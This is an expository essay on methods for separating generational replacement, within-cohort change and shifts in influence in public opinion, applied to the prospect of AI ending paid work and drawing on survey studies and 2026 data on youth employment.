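# Generational turnover, changed minds and lost influence when people no longer work

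## Three ways a society's values can change, and what the end of work would alter

Public opinion on most subjects shifts over the decades, and the same shift can have different causes. Support for a law, for example, may fall because its supporters have died and younger people who never liked it have taken their place, or because supporters have changed their minds. The law may also lose its majority without anyone changing their mind, because its supporters have stopped voting or lost influence in some other way. Sociologists, demographers and political scientists have worked for about a century on telling these causes apart. Their methods bear on the question of what would happen to people's values, and to their say in how society runs, if paid work ended for everyone, a prospect that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have made less remote.

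A hypothetical referendum shows how three different histories can produce the same result. Suppose 60% of a town's voters support a law at one vote and 48% support it at a second vote twenty years later. In the first case, 30% of the electorate died between the votes and an equal number of young people came of age. If 80% of the dead had supported the law and only 40% of the newcomers do, support drops by 0.3 × (80 − 40) = 12 points without anyone changing their mind. In the second, the voters are the same people, and twelve in every hundred switched from yes to no, or thirty switched to no and eighteen to yes, which gives the same totals. In the third, 600 of the town's 1,000 adults support the law at both dates, but turnout changes. It is equal on both sides at the first vote, then 78% among opponents and 48% among supporters at the second. That gives 312 votes against the law and 288 for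 it, so the yes share is again 48%.

A pollster who questioned every adult could identify the turnout explanation, because 60% would still say yes. To tell deaths and births from changed minds, the pollster would need at least the respondents' birth years, and ideally answers from the same people at both dates.

A cohort is a set of people born in the same span of years. Cohort replacement is change in a population's average that comes from younger cohorts entering and older ones dying. Within-cohort change is change over time in the average of a cohort's surviving members. Within-person change is a lasting change in one individual's views. Researchers can detect it only by following that individual over time, because a cohort's average can stay flat while a third of its members switch sides. Influence weight is a person's or group's share in determining a collective outcome, which can differ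 from their share of the population, as it does for the supporters who stayed at home.

An attitude is a judgement for or against a particular thing, such as a law or a party. A value is a broader standard, such as fairness or security, that a person applies to many such judgements. Values probably settle earlier than attitudes. *Generations and political change* (Van der Brug and Kritzinger, 2025) suggests that children may form basic views about fairness, and prejudices against minorities, at a very young age and largely under their parents' influence, while party loyalties take shape around the age of first voting. A person whose values have not changed may still adopt a new attitude to welfare payments, for example, once wages disappear. Voice is people's capacity to make their views affect collective decisions by voting, organising, bargaining or spending.

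### Age, period and cohort

An age effect is a difference that comes from people's stage of life, a period effect from the times everyone is living through, and a cohort effect from when people were born. Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, illustrates them with party loyalty in the United States around 1964. Americans who came of age during the New Deal of the 1930s may have remained more Democratic than people born earlier or later, which would be a cohort effect. Reaching middle age may have made the same people slightly more Republican, which would be an age effect. In 1964 the Democrats also benefited from the popularity of a recently assassinated president and from an opponent whom many considered too conservative to win, which is a period effect.

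If you know any two of a person's age, birth year and survey year, you can work out the third. For example, a 40-year-old surveyed in 2020 was born in 1980. This makes the three effects notoriously hard to separate by statistics alone.

Confusing cohort effects with age effects leads to bad forecasts. Van der Brug and Kritzinger note that young Europeans are keener on European unification than their elders, more willing to support environmental measures, more likely to protest and less likely to vote. If these are cohort effects, the young people's views will gradually become the majority's through cohort replacement. If they are age effects, today's protesters will become more passive and conservative as they get older, replacement will change little, and an ageing population will shift towards the views of the old.

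The idea of generational change goes back to Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist whose 1928 essay on "the problem of generations" compared a generation to a social class. People born at about the same time share a location in history, much as people of one class share a location in the economy, and that location exposes them to some experiences and closes off others. Mannheim thought that people born in the same year also had to live through the same upheavals together to develop a common outlook. In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder turned this idea into a research programme with an article on the cohort as a concept in the study of social change. Ryder argued that societies can change faster than most individuals can, because new people keep arriving who have less to unlearn. He preferred to compare a cohort to an ethnic group, since birth decides who belongs and membership may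 explain a good deal about people who have never organised or thought of themselves as a group.

Later researchers added the claim, now standard, that political views form mostly between about 15 and 25, the "formative" or "impressionable" years, and stay fairly stable afterwards. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart relied on it in the 1970s to predict that Europeans raised in post-war peace and prosperity would care less about material security than their parents did, and would continue to care less as they aged. Van der Brug and Kritzinger compare this kind of change to a diesel engine, slow to start and then very hard to stop. They also doubt that the formative years are as fixed as the theory requires, since people in a changing society may have formative experiences before 15 and after 25. The end of work would be a severe test of whether they are right.

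### Work as experience and as leverage

Work bears on people's values because it fills so much of their day, and on their voice because others want it done.

The most direct evidence on values in the European work comes from Ares and van Ditmars, as summarised by van der Brug and Kritzinger. They used British and Swiss household surveys, in which the same people are interviewed repeatedly, to trace political attitudes from adolescence into working life. Young people bound for different social classes already differed politically in early adulthood, before a career could have had much effect. These differences hardened as they entered the workplace and reached the class they would settle in. Van der Brug and Kritzinger attribute this to the influence of the people one meets at work. That is plausible, though people may also choose jobs that suit the opinions they already hold. Either way,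 work seems to reinforce differences that began with family and schooling, a smaller role than the idea that work makes us who we are would suggest.

Work gives people a voice because they can withhold their labour, and an employer who needs it has to offer something in return. Governments have also needed labour, for taxes and soldiers, and some political economists argue that rulers who stop needing their citizens will stop listening to them.

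In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2026) models on a small scale what people who own nothing else can get in exchange for their labour. Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Each novice works for one expert and absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that manuals cannot fully capture. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, no lender can repossess a skill, and wages cannot fall below zero, so they can offer only their labour. Machines that take over entry-level tasks make that labour less valuable. Output rises immediately, but some novices end up with worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves, so growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The opposite can happen if machines free the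 best experts to take on more novices.

This is theory, and it concerns skills. But if colleagues pass on attitudes as well as skills, as the British and Swiss results suggest they might, a technology that changes who works together will affect both.

### The scenario

The end of work is a scenario in which human labour has almost no market value at any age. Machines do nearly everything an employer would pay for, at a lower price than a person could afford to accept, and people of 20, 40 and 60 lose their place in the economy at about the same time. Discussions of this scenario often fail to distinguish three losses that can occur separately.

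Loss of wages means people no longer earn an income from labour, though a pension, a public payment or a dividend could replace it. Loss of occupation means they no longer have the routine, colleagues and standing that came with a job, or a ready answer to "what do you do?" Loss of usefulness means employers and states gain nothing from a person's work, so withholding it does them no harm.

People can already lack a wage, an occupation or usefulness without lacking all three. A worker laid off in a recession loses both wage and occupation, but employers will probably want such workers again. A retiree gives up an occupation, lives on a pension, and depends on younger people who still work and pay taxes. A lottery winner who resigns gives up both wage and occupation but still has enough money and would still be useful to employers. Someone in a post that a government keeps for its own sake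 has a wage and an occupation but little or no usefulness.

Of the three, only the loss of usefulness to employers follows from the scenario's definition. Whether people still had incomes would depend on taxes, transfers and who owned the machines. Whether they had something like an occupation would depend on how they and the institutions around them used the time. Their usefulness to the state is less certain, because the state would lose its revenue from taxing wages but might still want human soldiers, jurors or officials for a while. We can learn a fair amount about losing wages and occupation from studies of unemployment and retirement, but very little about losing usefulness, because nearly everyone studied lived in an economy that still depended on human labour.

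### Employment by age in late 2026

The world is a long way from the end of work, judging by headcounts. The best current figures for the United States come from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

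| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |

The study's main result comes from the last two rows. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is at 89% of its 2022 level, which is 19% lower than the 110% it would have reached if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The reduction comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals, and it is largest where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting with them.

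Researchers disagree about how much of this AI caused. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence predates chatbots, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings from four English-speaking countries, and found that the AI effect largely disappears once they separate it from the effect of remote work, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also control for remote work, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler supplied, and still find a gap. The two explanations are hard to separate, perhaps partly because they apply to the same jobs. Journal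 du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports, from French central bank figures, that the more a job lends itself to remote work, the easier it is to automate.

The French pattern resembles the American one. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations also fell, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

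Young Canadians have had a hard few years in the job market, but AI may not be the main cause. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada's Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) puts unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds above 20% by the middle of the year. But a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, also for Statistics Canada, list other possible causes, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. Teenagers seldom hold the office jobs that language models do best, which also counts against AI as the main cause.

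The weak market for young workers is well established in all three countries. AI has probably contributed in some occupations, but its role overall is unproven. Headcounts show the jobs employers have kept so far, which can lag well behind what machines can do, so none of this is a forecast. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in 2026 and found that they expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Two-thirds of the firms with 20 or more staff already used generative AI, mainly in support functions.

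### When the loss starts with the young

The gap among 22- to 25-year-olds could be an age effect or a cohort effect, and three and a half years of data is too little to tell which. If these people find steady work by 30, each new cohort will have a hard start and then return to the old pattern. If they never do, a cohort will have spent its formative years without the workplace experience that hardened political differences among young people in Britain and Switzerland, and the effects may last for life.

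Suppose the second happened in an extreme form, so that from some year on nobody entering adulthood found paid work, while everyone already employed stayed until retirement. If adult lives lasted sixty years and cohorts were of equal size, people who had never worked would make up a third of adults after twenty years and half after thirty. Any change in values caused by never having worked would spread at that pace, through cohort replacement. People who had never worked would be a minority for the first thirty years, and for most of that time each would have little influence, because the young vote less than their elders and they would have no labour to withhold. Older workers would still have wages, unions and the government's attention, and might or might not use them on behalf of the young.

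If people of all ages lost their work at the same time, opinion could shift within a few years as individuals changed their minds, before older generations died out. People without work would immediately make up almost the whole electorate, which would give them great voting power, but no group of workers would be left with the power to strike on anyone's behalf. Researchers would also have no unaffected age group for comparison.

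Even so, an event that reaches everyone at once can affect cohorts differently. Ryder observed that all cohorts respond to a shock to some extent, but their responses can be unequal, as they were to American women's suffrage, which Smith describes using work by Firebaugh and Chen. The Nineteenth Amendment gave women of every adult age the vote in 1920. Yet the longer a woman had lived under the old rules, the less likely she was to vote for the rest of her life, compared with men of her generation. Firebaugh and Chen could still detect the difference in elections between 1952 and 1988. It disappeared only among women who had been too young in 1920 to notice their exclusion, or who were born later.

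In that case, people gained a form of voice and many never got into the habit of using it, whereas the end of work would take a form of voice away. We can't tell from the suffrage case whether habits would also persist after such a loss. If they do, people who had worked for thirty years might go on organising and making demands long after their labour had stopped giving those demands any force, while those who were children when work ended would never have learned how.

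## Accounting methods that divide a change into its parts

In each version of the town's referendum, only one thing changed: who the voters were, what they thought, or who turned out. In real populations, all three change at once. Demographers separate the effects by writing a population's average opinion as a sum over groups and calculating how much of the change in that sum came from each source. The arithmetic is exact and requires no theory of why people think as they do, but interpreting the results is harder because a cohort's average can change without anyone in it changing their mind.

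### Splitting the change between two dates

Let s stand for a cohort's share of the population and m for its average opinion, such as the fraction of its members who support a law. The population mean M is the sum, over all cohorts, of share times average:

M = Σ s × m

At a later date, each cohort has a new share, s′, and a new average, m′, so the population mean is M′ = Σ s′ × m′. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk, 2026) divides the difference M′ − M into parts with a few lines of algebra.

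A cohort present at both dates used to contribute sm to the population mean and now contributes s′m′. Adding and subtracting s′m leaves the difference unchanged, and lets us write it as

s′m′ − sm = (s′ − s)m + s′(m′ − m)

The last term multiplies the change in opinion by the new share, so it still mixes the two kinds of change. Putting s + (s′ − s) in place of s′ separates them:

s′m′ − sm = (s′ − s)m + s(m′ − m) + (s′ − s)(m′ − m)

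The cohort's contribution is the area of a rectangle s wide and m high. If s and m both grow, the added area is a strip along one side, a strip along the top, and a small corner where the strips meet.

Cohorts that have come of age since the first date add s′m′, and cohorts that have died out take away sm. Collecting the terms over all cohorts gives three totals, which add up exactly to M′ − M:

- Composition is the sum of (s′ − s)m for cohorts present at both dates, plus s′m′ for those that entered, minus sm for those that left.
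- Within-cohort change is the sum of s(m′ − m) for cohorts present at both dates.
- Interaction is the sum of (s′ − s)(m′ − m) for the same cohorts.

Composition is mostly cohort replacement, but it also includes migration that makes one cohort larger relative to the others. A new cohort adds a positive term to the formula even if hardly any of its members support the law. But shares must add up to 1, so the new cohort's share reduces the other cohorts' combined share, and the newcomers raise the population mean only if their own average is above it.

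Keskintürk applied the split to the General Social Survey (GSS), which has put the same questions to new samples of American adults since 1972. Support for laws against interracial marriage fell by 4.5 points between the early and late 1970s. Composition accounts for 1.8 points, within-cohort change for 2.4 and interaction for 0.2, which sum to 4.4 because of rounding. The table adds the next three steps, in percentage points.

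| Surveys compared | Support for a ban | Total change | Composition | Within cohorts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 and 1975–79 | 36.7% to 32.2% | −4.5 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| 1975–79 and 1980–84 | 32.2% to 27.5% | −4.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 1980–84 and 1985–89 | 27.5% to 23.3% | −4.1 | −2.5 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| 1985–89 and 1990–94 | 23.3% to 16.4% | −6.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 |

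Support fell by almost the same amount in the first two steps, but for different reasons. Over all four steps, composition accounts for 11.4 of the 20.3 points and within-cohort change for 9.1. I trust those totals more than any single row.

The survey began in 1972, so the first two bands are closer together than the others, which leaves less time for deaths and births between them. Some cohorts are also very small. The earliest surveys included only five people born between 1880 and 1884, all of whom favoured a ban.

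The size of the interaction term depends on a convention, but the term is small throughout, so the choice matters little here. Keskintürk multiplies each change in opinion by the cohort's starting share. Multiplying by the final share would add the interaction to within-cohort change, and using the average of the two shares and the two opinions would divide it equally between the other terms. Where the interaction is large, analysts who use different conventions can get different answers from the same data without making a mistake.

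### Firebaugh's two slopes

The step-by-step split requires a decent estimate for every cohort at every date. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a linear method that needs only two slopes. It fits one equation to all respondents from all the surveys:

opinion = constant + p × survey year + q × birth year

Here p is the yearly change in opinion among people born in the same year, and q is the difference in the same survey between people born a year apart. The two parts of the trend are then

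within-cohort change = p × years between the first and last survey

cohort replacement = q × rise in the population's mean birth year

Suppose support for a law rises by 0.2 points per survey year and by 0.4 points per birth year, and that over 40 years the mean birth year rises by 35. Within-cohort change is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and cohort replacement is 0.4 × 35 = 14, for a total of 22. Replacement is slower in an ageing society because the mean birth year equals the survey year minus the mean age. In this example, the mean birth year rises by 35 years instead of 40 because the average adult is five years older at the end.

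In the United States, ageing has done very little to slow the change produced by cohort replacement. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, found almost no correlation (0.025) between survey year and respondents' age in the GSS up to 2008, against 0.507 between survey year and birth year. Davis compares ageing to climbing a ladder with fixed rungs, and cohort replacement to standing on an escalator. Even if people's opinions vary with age, ageing cannot move the national average much while the mix of ages stays the same. Davis also shows that neither slope isolates a single effect, because age, period and cohort overlap. The slope for survey year (p) combines the period and age effects, and the slope for birth year (q) is the cohort effect minus the age effect.

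*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applies the method to the share of Americans who consider sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all". The share rose about 47 points between 1973 and 2018. The slope for survey year, 0.60 points per year over 45 years, gives 27.2 points of within-cohort change. The slope for birth year, 0.42 points per birth year, gives 17.4 points of replacement. The two parts add up to 2.4 points less than the total because straight lines fit the data imperfectly.

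The results differ when the period is split. From 1973 to 1991 replacement added 4.8 points while within-cohort change subtracted 4.6, so opinion seemed hardly to move. From 2002 to 2018 within-cohort change added 21.0 points and replacement added 8.2. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, found a similar contrast in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988, with turnover contributing steadily and individual change irregularly.

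The end of work could shift opinion abruptly, and a single slope fitted to forty years of surveys would make a one-year jump look like a gradual drift over the whole period. Short intervals are better for finding such a jump, but they give noisier estimates.

A large replacement term also doesn't prove that formative experiences caused the differences between cohorts. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in the population's race and ethnicity, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance, the replacement effect for the full period shrank by 46%. Newer cohorts may have been more accepting partly because more of them had been to college, for example, or fewer went to church. A cohort that grew up without work would probably also differ from older cohorts in several such ways.

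### Why a cohort can change when nobody in it does

Firebaugh, like Kranjac and Wagmiller, treats change within cohorts as individuals changing their minds. Keskintürk sets out the conditions for this interpretation. Whether people enter or leave a cohort, or agree to answer surveys, must not depend on their opinion. Researchers must measure shares and averages without error. The boundaries between groups must be stable and must not depend on the opinion being studied. One group's opinion must not depend on another group's size. The three terms add up to the total change whether or not these conditions hold, so a correct sum is not evidence that the interpretation is right.

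Selective death breaks the first condition. If half of a cohort of 1,000 people support a law, and 200 supporters and 100 opponents die over twenty years, then 300 of the 700 survivors support it, or 43%. The accounts record a seven-point fall within the cohort, though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can look for selective death by linking survey answers to death records. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* does this to compare death rates among liberals and conservatives in an American panel study.

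Migration can have the same effect, and so can a change in whom the interviewers reach. The GSS leaves out elderly people in institutions, so a cohort loses members to nursing homes as well as to death. It also began interviewing in Spanish in 2006. Of the 769 respondents in 2006–2008 who gave their background as Mexican, Puerto Rican, Spanish or other Spanish, Davis counts 344 who were interviewed in Spanish. Many of them might not have taken part when interviews were only in English, and they joined cohorts that the survey had been following for decades.

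The condition about boundaries is especially important for studies of work. People can change their employment status but not their birth year, so birth year meets the condition and employment status does not. Suppose 50% of employed people and 70% of jobless people support a basic income, and joblessness rises from 10% to 50%. If those who lose their jobs come to think like the people already out of work, both groups' averages stay the same while overall support rises from 52% to 60%. An analyst who grouped people by employment would attribute all eight points to composition, even though they all came from people changing their minds. Grouping by birth year would avoid this error.

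Even if nobody died, moved away or dropped out, a cohort's average would show only the net result of its members' changes. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) write average change as the product of three quantities: the proportion of people who moved, how far they moved, and the share of them who moved up minus the share who moved down. A rise of 5 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved up by 5, or that a tenth of the cohort moved up by 50. It could also mean that everybody moved by 25 points, 60% of them up and 40% down (25 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 5), in which case the average would hide most of the change.

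Interviewing the same people again helps, but a person may also give a different answer because they misheard the question or were in a passing mood. Keskintürk and colleagues conclude that researchers can narrow down how many people changed and by how much, but can reliably identify which ones changed only under very limited conditions.

### Accounts that follow every individual

With a full census that identifies each person, the accounts can separate survivors who changed from people who came or went. Beheim and Baldini (2012), in *Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change*, derived the equation for this case, building on the Price equation of evolutionary biology:

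G(M′ − M) = b(births − M) − d(deaths − M) + i(immigrants − M) − e(emigrants − M) + k × r

G is the later population divided by the earlier one. The letters b, d, i and e are the numbers of births, deaths, immigrants and emigrants per member of the original population, and the words in brackets stand for each group's average opinion. k is the fraction of the original population that remains, and r is the average amount by which those individuals changed their opinions. A death therefore raises the mean if the dead person's opinion was below it.

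Beheim and Baldini illustrate this with a population of five, three of whom have a trait, so the mean is 0.6. One person with the trait emigrates and one without it dies. Of the three who remain, the two with the trait give it up. Four children are born, two of them with the trait, and an immigrant with the trait arrives. The mean is now 3 out of 8, or 0.375. Individual change lowers the mean by 0.25, and births and emigration lower it by 0.05 each. The death and the immigrant together raise it by 0.125, so the net fall is 0.225.

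They then simulated an island with about 1,000 settlers, a fifth of whom followed an invented creed called Snoobism, and took a census every five years for 270 years. Snoobs had more children and lower death rates than other islanders, but their share stayed at 20–25% for a century because more people abandoned the creed than adopted it. Once this net loss stopped, Snoobism spread to nearly everyone. These opposing effects could not be seen in the population average during that century, but the accounts showed them from the start.

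Beheim and Baldini caution that the terms are correlations, so a large one does not identify a cause. For instance, Snoobs died less often partly because they were younger, and they were younger because they had larger families. The terms also depend on one another, since a person who changes sides and then dies before the next census counts only as a death. The simulated islanders also tended to copy the majority, which violates Keskintürk's condition that one group's opinion should not depend on another's size. People who lose their work together would presumably influence one another too.

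### Counting influence instead of heads

All these methods give each person equal weight. To describe a collective decision, in which some people count for more than others, we can replace each group's population share s with its influence weight w:

influence-weighted mean = Σ w × m

Weighting groups by influence instead of headcount extends the standard method and needs its own justification. The algebra still works because it requires only that the shares add up to 1. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) provides a precedent for using weights other than headcount, since it weights each family of political parties by its share of politicians' tweets. Holding those shares at their 2017 levels isolates changes in how uncivil each family was, and holding the rates of incivility at their 2017 levels isolates changes in who was posting. However, researchers can count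 tweets but not influence over a decision.

Suppose an old group makes up 40% of a population and has mean support of 0.30 for a policy, while a middle group makes up the other 60% and has mean support of 0.50. Everyone has equal influence at first, so the headcount mean and the influence-weighted mean are both 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42. The old group then dies, the middle group's support rises to 0.55, and a young group with support of 0.70 enters and makes up 40% of the population. The headcount mean rises to 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.61. But if the young group has only 10% of the influence, the influence-weighted mean is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.565.

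| | By headcount | By influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at the start | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Composition | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Within-group change | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.015 |
| Mean at the end | 0.61 | 0.565 |

Each young person here has a sixth of the influence of a middle-aged one, but the outcome differs from the headcount mean by only 0.045. This gap is the sum of (w − s) × m′ over the groups, so unequal influence changes a decision only to the extent that those who gain influence disagree with those who lose it. If all the groups hold the same average opinion, the gap is zero.

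Cohorts may be the wrong groups for measuring this. In the town's referendum, opponents of the law turned out at a higher rate than supporters. If the gap was the same in every cohort, and the cohorts had the same overall turnout, weighting each cohort by its turnout would leave the mean at 60%, although the law received 48% of the vote. The weighted method therefore also assumes that the influential members of each group think like the rest of it. If they don't, researchers have to weight individuals or use finer groups. Since nobody observes influence directly, researchers should also try several plausible sets of weights and check whether the conclusion holds.

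Influence weights are relative, so if the end of work reduced the influence of every age group by the same proportion, the cohorts' weights would not change. The loss appears only if the calculation includes whoever gained influence. Suppose the owners of the machines are 5% of adults and 30% of them support a policy, compared with 60% of everyone else. With equal influence, average support is 58.5%. If the owners come to have half the influence, weighted support falls to 45% and the policy loses its majority, though an opinion poll would still show 58.5% support.

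## Surveys repeated with new samples: how much change comes from new generations

Either explanation of social change can look right when a study covers only one question. In the GSS, cohort replacement accounted for a little over half of the fall in support for laws against interracial marriage, but well under half of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships. To see which pattern is more common, researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of questions. They mostly use repeated cross-sections, which are surveys given to a new sample each time, like the GSS.

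### Hundreds of questions in one country

*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) examined 283 items that the GSS asked about at least four times, over at least twenty years, between 1972 and 2018. About four-fifths concern opinions, and the rest behaviour, status or identity, such as voting or living alone. Hout classed an item as liberal or conservative by whether it correlated with calling oneself liberal or conservative, and found no clear lean in 29% of the items. Hout then compared the tenth of respondents born most recently with the tenth born earliest, and the latest surveys with the earliest.

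| Share of all items | Newest cohorts compared with oldest | Within cohorts over time |
|---|---|---|
| More liberal | 60% | 48% |
| More conservative | 5% | 11% |
| No trend | 6% | 12% |
| No political lean | 29% | 29% |

Liberal trends outnumbered conservative ones by twelve to one between cohorts and by more than four to one within them. Davis had called the differences between cohorts America's social "climate" and the trends within them its "weather". In the 1980s, conservative trends within cohorts partly hid the liberal differences between them, but over the whole half-century both were mostly liberal.

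Attitudes to premarital sex changed almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all, and neither group's views changed much afterwards. Views on marijuana, by contrast, shifted in both directions within every cohort. Support for legalising it fell through the 1980s, was 17% in 1987, and rose to 67% by 2018.

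Generational replacement can also eventually stop producing change if new cohorts no longer differ from earlier ones. Each cohort born up to 1966 was less attached than the one before to the idea that men should be the breadwinners, but people born over the next thirty years hold very similar views to one another. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Households*, compared 43 attitudes in the mid-1970s and in 2006–2008 and argued that the process behind the long liberal trend was slowly eroding. Hout's results support this for gender roles but not for same-sex relationships, which Americans born around 1990 accept far more readily than baby boomers do.

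Attitudes to money and security, which the end of work would affect most directly, varied more with events than with birth year. Americans were optimistic about their future standard of living in 1987, much less so in 1994, optimistic again by 2000, and then increasingly pessimistic until 2012, with only small differences between cohorts. Confidence in banks fell, recovered and fell again. Economic inequality grew greatly over the period, but none of the largest changes in opinion were about inequality.

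### Change among people over 60

*Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) found that the attitudes of cohorts aged 60 and over changed significantly, often by more than those of cohorts aged 18 to 39, and usually towards greater tolerance. The study used 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004, covering attitudes to historically subordinate groups such as women and African Americans, civil liberties for unpopular groups, and private matters such as the right to die. The results count against the idea that adults settle their views for life by 25.

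Danigelis told Live Science, in *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, that at least on race, older people probably changed more because they started with more negative views and so had more room to change. Some of the change may also reflect differences in who died between surveys, since the surveys did not follow the same individuals.

The press release was titled *Aging makes us more liberal not more conservative*, which is a stronger claim than the study can support. Americans of all ages were becoming more tolerant between 1972 and 2004, so a cohort may have changed along with the rest of the country and not because its members were getting older. The study does show that cohorts past 60 can still change a good deal, which counts against the idea that only the young would adapt their views to a world without work.

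### Sensitive subjects in eight countries

Researchers describe the two extremes with two models. In the settled dispositions model, people form baseline attitudes early in life and, as adults, depart from them only briefly. In the active updating model, adults revise their attitudes in response to events and keep the revisions. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, asked whether the better model depends on the topic. They used 56 World Values Survey items from 1981 to 2020 for Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

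For each item in each country, they fitted one equation that predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone, and another that also lets every cohort follow its own straight line over time. They then divided the share of variation that the simpler equation explains by the share that the fuller one explains:

τ = R² (cohort only) ÷ R² (cohort plus change within cohorts)

If cohorts never change, the additional lines add nothing and τ is close to 1. In simulated data, τ was 0.98 when all change came from replacement, 0.72 when cohorts also changed, and 0.07 when cohorts started out alike and changed together.

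To measure sensitivity, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey recruited 802 people online and asked how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked high in most countries, as did race and immigration in Sweden. The more sensitive an item was, the more its change tended to follow cohort lines. An increase of one standard deviation in sensitivity was associated with an increase in τ of about 0.15, ranging from 0.147 in Sweden to 0.158 in Mexico. Sensitivity was not clearly related to how much opinion changed overall, and opinion on most items hardly changed in four decades.

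People may hold beliefs on sensitive subjects more firmly, or they may rarely find out what others think because nobody brings them up. Both explanations fit the data. Confidence in institutions more often changed within cohorts. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts shifted around the time of the trials of the former military dictatorship.

τ can be high even when replacement produced only half of a trend. Suppose opinion rises by one point per birth year, and also by one point per survey year within every cohort. If the mix of ages stays constant, replacement and within-cohort change each produce half of the national trend. Yet τ is 0.89 if the surveys span 40 years and the respondents' ages span 60, with both evenly distributed. It is this high because birth year varies more than survey year.

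Hout's figures have a similar bias toward replacement. Hout measured how much birth year and survey year each improved the prediction of an answer, and birth year added more for 195 of the 283 items (69%). In the example just given, where the two processes contribute equally, Hout's measure would be 1.8 times as large for birth year as for survey year. Both studies show that birth year predicts people's views well, but their evidence on how much of the change came from replacement is weaker than it looks.

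### Worry and satisfaction in Gallup polls

Clark, Chick and colleagues (2026), in *Generational Shifts and Gendered Divides*, analyzed American Gallup polls from 2000 to 2024 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Period effects accounted for much of the change they found, and cohort effects for little. They mainly studied the gap between men and women, which stayed about the same because men's and women's views changed in parallel.

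Part of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. *The gender gap in politics is not widening* (Petrova, 2026) reports that respondents rated how much they worried about seven problems, including hunger, crime and access to healthcare, and how satisfied they were with abortion policy, gun laws and the acceptance of LGBTQ people. Worry rose during the 2008 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic, then mostly subsided. People can worry less about crime because there is less of it, without any change in their values. The researchers also controlled for education and political ideology, which may have removed real differences between cohorts, as similar controls did for attitudes to same-sex relationships.

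Opinion on more settled moral questions can also change quickly. Gayety's *Support for same-sex marriage and transgender rights has declined new poll finds* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in Gallup's May 2026 poll, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. The share who consider same-sex relationships morally acceptable also rose until 2022, according to the Survey Center on American Life (2026). If young adults are still more supportive of same-sex marriage than the people who are dying, generational replacement was pushing support up during those years, so the fall within cohorts must have been larger than six points.

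### Why age, period and cohort can't be fully separated

The larger difficulty is that age equals survey year minus birth year. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review more than half a century of attempts to get round this. Suppose an opinion depends on all three in a straight line:

opinion = constant + α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

Here α, π and γ are the age, period and cohort slopes, in points per year. Because age − survey year + birth year is always zero, we can add any number v to the age slope, subtract it from the period slope and add it to the cohort slope, and every predicted answer stays the same:

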